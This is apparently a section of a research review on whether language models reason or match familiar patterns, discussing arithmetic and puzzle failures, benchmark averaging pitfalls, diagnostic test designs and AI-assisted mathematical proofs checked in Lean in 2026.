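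A model can also fail at a procedure it has learned because its output is limited, as when it has to answer at once or runs out of tokens. But GPT-3 had room to write out the steps in the scratchpad experiment and still failed on larger problems. The best remaining alternative explanation is that the scratchpad format may have been hard to extend to larger numbers. GPT-3's failures are therefore fairly good evidence that it had not learned a general procedure for multiplication. Such failures are much weaker evidence when a model's accuracy declines about as fast as its error rate on individual steps would predict.

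People also fail at long mental arithmetic. Someone who can multiply 27 by 49 in their head will probably fail with two five-digit numbers, which take 25 one-digit products and a long addition. We would still say this person knows long multiplication, because they could do it on paper. Dziri and colleagues point out that people can multiply two three-digit numbers after learning the basic rules, while GPT-4 got only 59% right. But GPT-4 got that score without writing out any steps. With scratchpad examples it scored 92%, which is a fairer comparison with a person working on paper.

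Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Their running-total task gave models both the plan and the numbers, and accuracy still fell as the task got longer. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. The researchers conclude that failing to execute a long task is not the same as being unable to reason. They also note that people, unlike the models, usually get better at a task as they practice it.

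Their own definition of a reasoning task, however, requires both planning and execution, so a model that can't execute a long plan fails at long reasoning tasks even if the plan is sound. They also infer that the models in the Apple study had a correct plan for the Tower of Hanoi, because the models followed it for many moves. But a model that had memorized common openings would also start correctly, so correct early moves are only weak evidence of a plan.

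### From high scores to reasoning

High accuracy on three-digit multiplication does not prove that a model has learned long multiplication. The model might instead remember the same product with the factors swapped, or combine familiar fragments. Some correct answers follow incorrect working, as Chapra and colleagues found in about one case in seven. Dziri and colleagues suggest that models can solve some tasks in fewer steps than the tasks seem to require, because the training data contain enough similar questions and answers.

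A high score is stronger evidence of reasoning when training covers only a tiny share of the possible problems, as it did when GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers. The evidence is stronger still when the test problems are larger than any in training. The small transformers that trained on 20-digit numbers and then added 100-digit ones must have learned something about addition that doesn't depend on a particular length.

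High accuracy at familiar sizes shows that a model is reliable on problems of that kind, which may be all a user needs. To find out how it will do on larger problems, researchers must either learn how it gets its answers or test it on those problems directly.

### When researchers can know what is beyond training

Both inferences depend on knowing which problems lie outside the training range. Researchers who train a model from scratch know this exactly. Those who fine-tune an existing model usually don't know what it was trained on before, so they can only be sure that a problem is outside the fine-tuning range.

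Outsiders usually don't know how many examples of each problem size a commercial model trained on. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how many eight-disk Tower of Hanoi solutions were in the training data of the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested. A failure at eight disks could therefore be a failure to generalize, if the models saw too few similar examples, or a failure to learn, if they saw plenty.

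Rameshkumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning models can't handle problems more complex than those typical of their training. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training data, so they inferred its complexity from public knowledge graphs and collections of proofs. Developers may also have trained these models on artificial problems much deeper than anything in public collections.

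Generating new problems for each test reduces the chance that a model has memorized the answers. *BeyondBench* draws its problems from sets of more than 10¹⁵ possibilities, so a model is very unlikely to have seen any given problem before. It reports that models scoring above 90% on fixed tests such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on equivalent generated problems. But its generated tasks include the Tower of Hanoi and finding the cheapest order in which to multiply matrices, which are very different from GSM8K's grade-school word problems, so the gap doesn't show how much of the GSM8K score came from memorized questions.

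A problem can be new to a model and still be of a familiar kind and size. Almost any product of two nine-digit numbers is new to a model, even if it has trained on a million others. Researchers can be more certain that a problem goes beyond a model's training if they invent the rules as well as the numbers, as Koplow and colleagues did with hidden switches and Sun, Cao and colleagues did with a new programming language.

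### How an average hides a cliff

A test can also give a misleading score because of its mix of problems. Suppose 90% of its items are shallow and a model gets 99% of those right, but it fails every deep item. Its average score is 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%. A second model that gets 89% of items right at every depth has the same score. The table shows how the two would compare on tests with other mixtures:

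| Share of deep items in the test | Model that fails all deep items | Model equally accurate at every depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 89% |
| 10% | 89% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 89% |
| All | 0% | 89% |

On a test with no deep items, the model with the cliff looks better. An average can also understate progress on deep items. In the original mixture, solving half of them would raise the first model's average by only five points.

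The graph benchmark on which OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% is a real case. Its hard section has 7,770 graphs, and its designers measured difficulty by the number of nodes. Rameshkumar and colleagues used a standard formula for the average distance between two nodes in a random graph:

(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + ½

N is the number of nodes and p is the chance that any two are linked. The hard section has at least 26 nodes and a p of at least 0.3, which gives an average distance of at most about 1.8. With 50 nodes and a p of 0.3, the formula gives about 1.7. Larger graphs take longer to read but are no deeper, because each extra node adds new shortcuts.

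The same benchmark had looked difficult in 2023, when an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family scored between 63% and 83%, depending on the prompt. The reasoning models really did improve on those scores, but their results couldn't show how they would perform at a depth of 100.

Whether this matters depends on the use. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that most questions in real knowledge graphs are shallow enough for reasoning models, so average accuracy is a fair guide to the typical question. But the same graphs contain much deeper questions. For example, counting the asteroids that were discovered between one of Jupiter's large companion asteroids and the asteroid 4239 Goodman takes 177 steps in a database built from Wikidata.

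Accuracy averaged over single tries can hide unreliability as well as the effect of problem depth. A score of 97% could come from a model that always fails the same 3% of questions, or from one that has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try. If each question were asked four times, the first model would answer 97% of them correctly all four times, while the second would do so for about 89%.

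*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 easy questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The researchers built the families from questions that at least one model had already failed, so the gap is probably smaller on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the test is better evidence about reliability than about long chains of steps.

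### Tests that separate the explanations

A single score at each problem size can't show why a model fails. Better tests change one part of the task and see whether the result fits matching, occasional errors or a shortage of computation:

| Test | Matching familiar fragments | Sound procedure, occasional errors | Too little room for the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out some depths and widths | Accuracy depends on how familiar the parts and their arrangement are | Accuracy falls as fast as results on smaller problems predict | Accuracy falls once the work passes a certain amount |
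| Score every step | Mistakes cluster at unfamiliar steps, and some right answers follow wrong steps | Most steps are right, and mistakes are scattered | Steps are right until the output ends, or the model skips them |
| Restart from a correct intermediate state | Helps if the state resembles a familiar starting point | Helps by a predictable amount | Helps once the remaining work fits |
| Ask for a program | Works for common procedures but not for new ones | Works even at sizes where the model fails by hand | Works even at sizes where the model fails by hand |
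| Repeat with close variants | The same unfamiliar variants fail each time | Different tries fail | Nearly all variants of one size fail |

Researchers should hold out problem sizes both inside and beyond the training range. For example, they could train a model on problems of depth 2, 4, 6 and 10, then test it at depths 8 and 12. If it succeeds at 8 and fails at 12, the absence of depth 12 from training doesn't by itself explain the failure. They should hold out widths separately in the same way, and can add irrelevant text to keep the prompts equal in length.

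The benchmark by Chapra and colleagues is a good example of scoring every step. It keeps the content of a task the same while adding updates, and it separates unfinished and unreadable answers from wrong ones. In one failed attempt, a model had to rotate a 3 × 3 grid by a quarter turn but wrote its mirror image, then carried the mistake through the remaining steps. An ordinary test would have recorded only that the final grid was wrong.

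On the variables task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failed attempts first went wrong after about 18 updates on average, and Llama 3.3 70B's after about four. Llama seems to have had trouble with the basic operations, whereas Claude could usually perform them but eventually lost track. In 69.5% of all failures on this task, the mistake was wrongly giving a new value to a variable that already had one.

Chapra and colleagues also tested different prompts on 20 alliances problems with 15 updates each. Claude solved none of them, with or without an instruction to restate everything it knew after each update. It solved four when the prompt labeled each agent's position. Four is a small number, but the result suggests that part of the difficulty was telling the agents apart rather than the number of updates.

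Restarting the model partway through a problem gives the clearest numerical prediction. If a model has a constant error rate and solves 25% of problems from the beginning, it should solve 50% from the halfway point, because it has a 50% chance of completing each half and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the halfway point comes after 127 moves, when only the largest disk is left on the first peg. Researchers should tell the model which stage of the plan it has reached as well as where the disks are. Otherwise the model has the added problem of working out what to do next.

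Each of these tests can mislead on its own. A model may have memorized a program, so asking for one is more informative when the rules are new. Repeated failure on the same variants doesn't prove matching. Pushkin and Abbé found that models with a correct rule for Checkers Jumping kept making the same few wrong moves. An explanation is much more convincing if it correctly predicts the results of several tests.

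### Matching, unreliable execution and degrees of reasoning

The evidence for pattern matching is strongest where researchers controlled the training data, as when they fine-tuned GPT-3 or trained small transformers on data with deliberate gaps. Pattern matching also explains why a model can solve almost any scrambled sliding puzzle but fail on one that is nearly finished. It doesn't explain as well how small transformers learned to add numbers five times as long as any in training.

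The idea that a model has learned a sound procedure but carries it out unreliably fits reasoning models better, especially on long, repetitive tasks. It explains why they can write a correct program for a puzzle they can't finish move by move, at least when they haven't memorized the program. But it doesn't easily explain why Claude made its first mistake sooner with twelve disks than with ten.

Both explanations can be true of the same model on different tasks, which is a good reason to treat reasoning as a matter of degree. Dziri and colleagues set the standard at full mastery, meaning 100% accuracy both inside and outside the training range. That standard suits a calculator, but no person would meet it in mental arithmetic. It is more useful to measure how far beyond its training a model can go, how accurately, and with how much help.

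Almost any result could then count as some degree of reasoning. To avoid this, researchers can choose a threshold before the test, such as 95% accuracy on problems twice as deep as any in training. A model might meet the threshold for addition but not for logic puzzles, and researchers could report both results without having to decide whether the model reasons in general.

### What proofs of open problems add

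In 2026, AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems with arguments far longer than the solutions to the puzzles that models had failed. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be one unit apart. For decades, mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on square grids came close to the maximum. The model found arrangements with many more unit-distance pairs, and outside mathematicians checked the proof.

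The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no added program to search through proof strategies. It can't have copied the proof, because nobody had one. The proof used well-known ideas from algebraic number theory, so it could be described as a combination of familiar fragments. But if matching only works for combinations close to those in training, the model should have failed here.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which about 10,000 agents working at the same time proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time, even if the force on it is smooth. They took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They could run code, and staff used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups of agents.

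Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, took another 17 hours. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much this kind of checking can cover. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof and that two other programs confirmed it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

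Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed. Without a checker, an author would need an error rate below about one module in 250,000 to have an even chance of getting every module right. With a checker, the author can make many more mistakes, as long as they repair each one.

Lean also shortens the chain of steps that each new proof needs. Mathematicians can reuse smaller results that others have already added to its library, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. A new proof can therefore start from intermediate results known to be correct, much as in the restart test.

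Language models are less dependable checkers. Rameshkumar and colleagues asked reasoning models to find errors in real mathematical proofs, and accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer.

Mathematicians now treat checked and unchecked arguments very differently. In December, OpenAI published two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the ordinary one. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that only one has a Lean proof. Morrison helped develop the mathematics behind the other, but jokes that it may be nonsense until someone checks it in Lean.

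The checked proof also covers less than the papers do, though one counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

These results are strong evidence that language models can produce long, correct and new chains of reasoning, but poor evidence of how often a single unchecked chain is right. A multiplication test counts every failure, whereas a search for a proof needs only one success, and OpenAI also set agents to work on the other open Millennium problems. People also contributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

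### The practical advice of 2023

Dziri and colleagues suggested using transformers for problems that take only a few steps and for tasks where an approximate answer is good enough, such as finding the leading digit of a product. They also suggested adding planning modules and methods that let a model refine its answers.

With reasoning models, the advice to give a model only a few steps at a time is too cautious as a general rule, since GPT-5 could keep a running total through more than 2,100 additions. It is still good advice for designing a larger system. For example, the program that solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi had the model produce only one move at a time.

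Even a small error rate matters over many steps. Chapra and colleagues advise against relying on a model for more than about 20 steps if it gets fewer than 93% of steps right. That threshold is lenient, because a model that gets 93% of steps right would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 23% of the time.

The field mostly scores answers without partial credit. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only correct final answers, and Lean rejects a proof with any invalid step. Partial credit can still help early in training, as it did with the Manufactoria puzzles.

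Of the three suggestions Dziri and colleagues made, the one about planning and refinement came closest to how models later developed. They made it because they thought that choosing one word at a time limited a model's ability to recover from errors. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, but many can now plan, notice mistakes and try again within the same answer, without a separate module. None of the three suggestions included letting a model run code, which has since helped most on problems with a known procedure.
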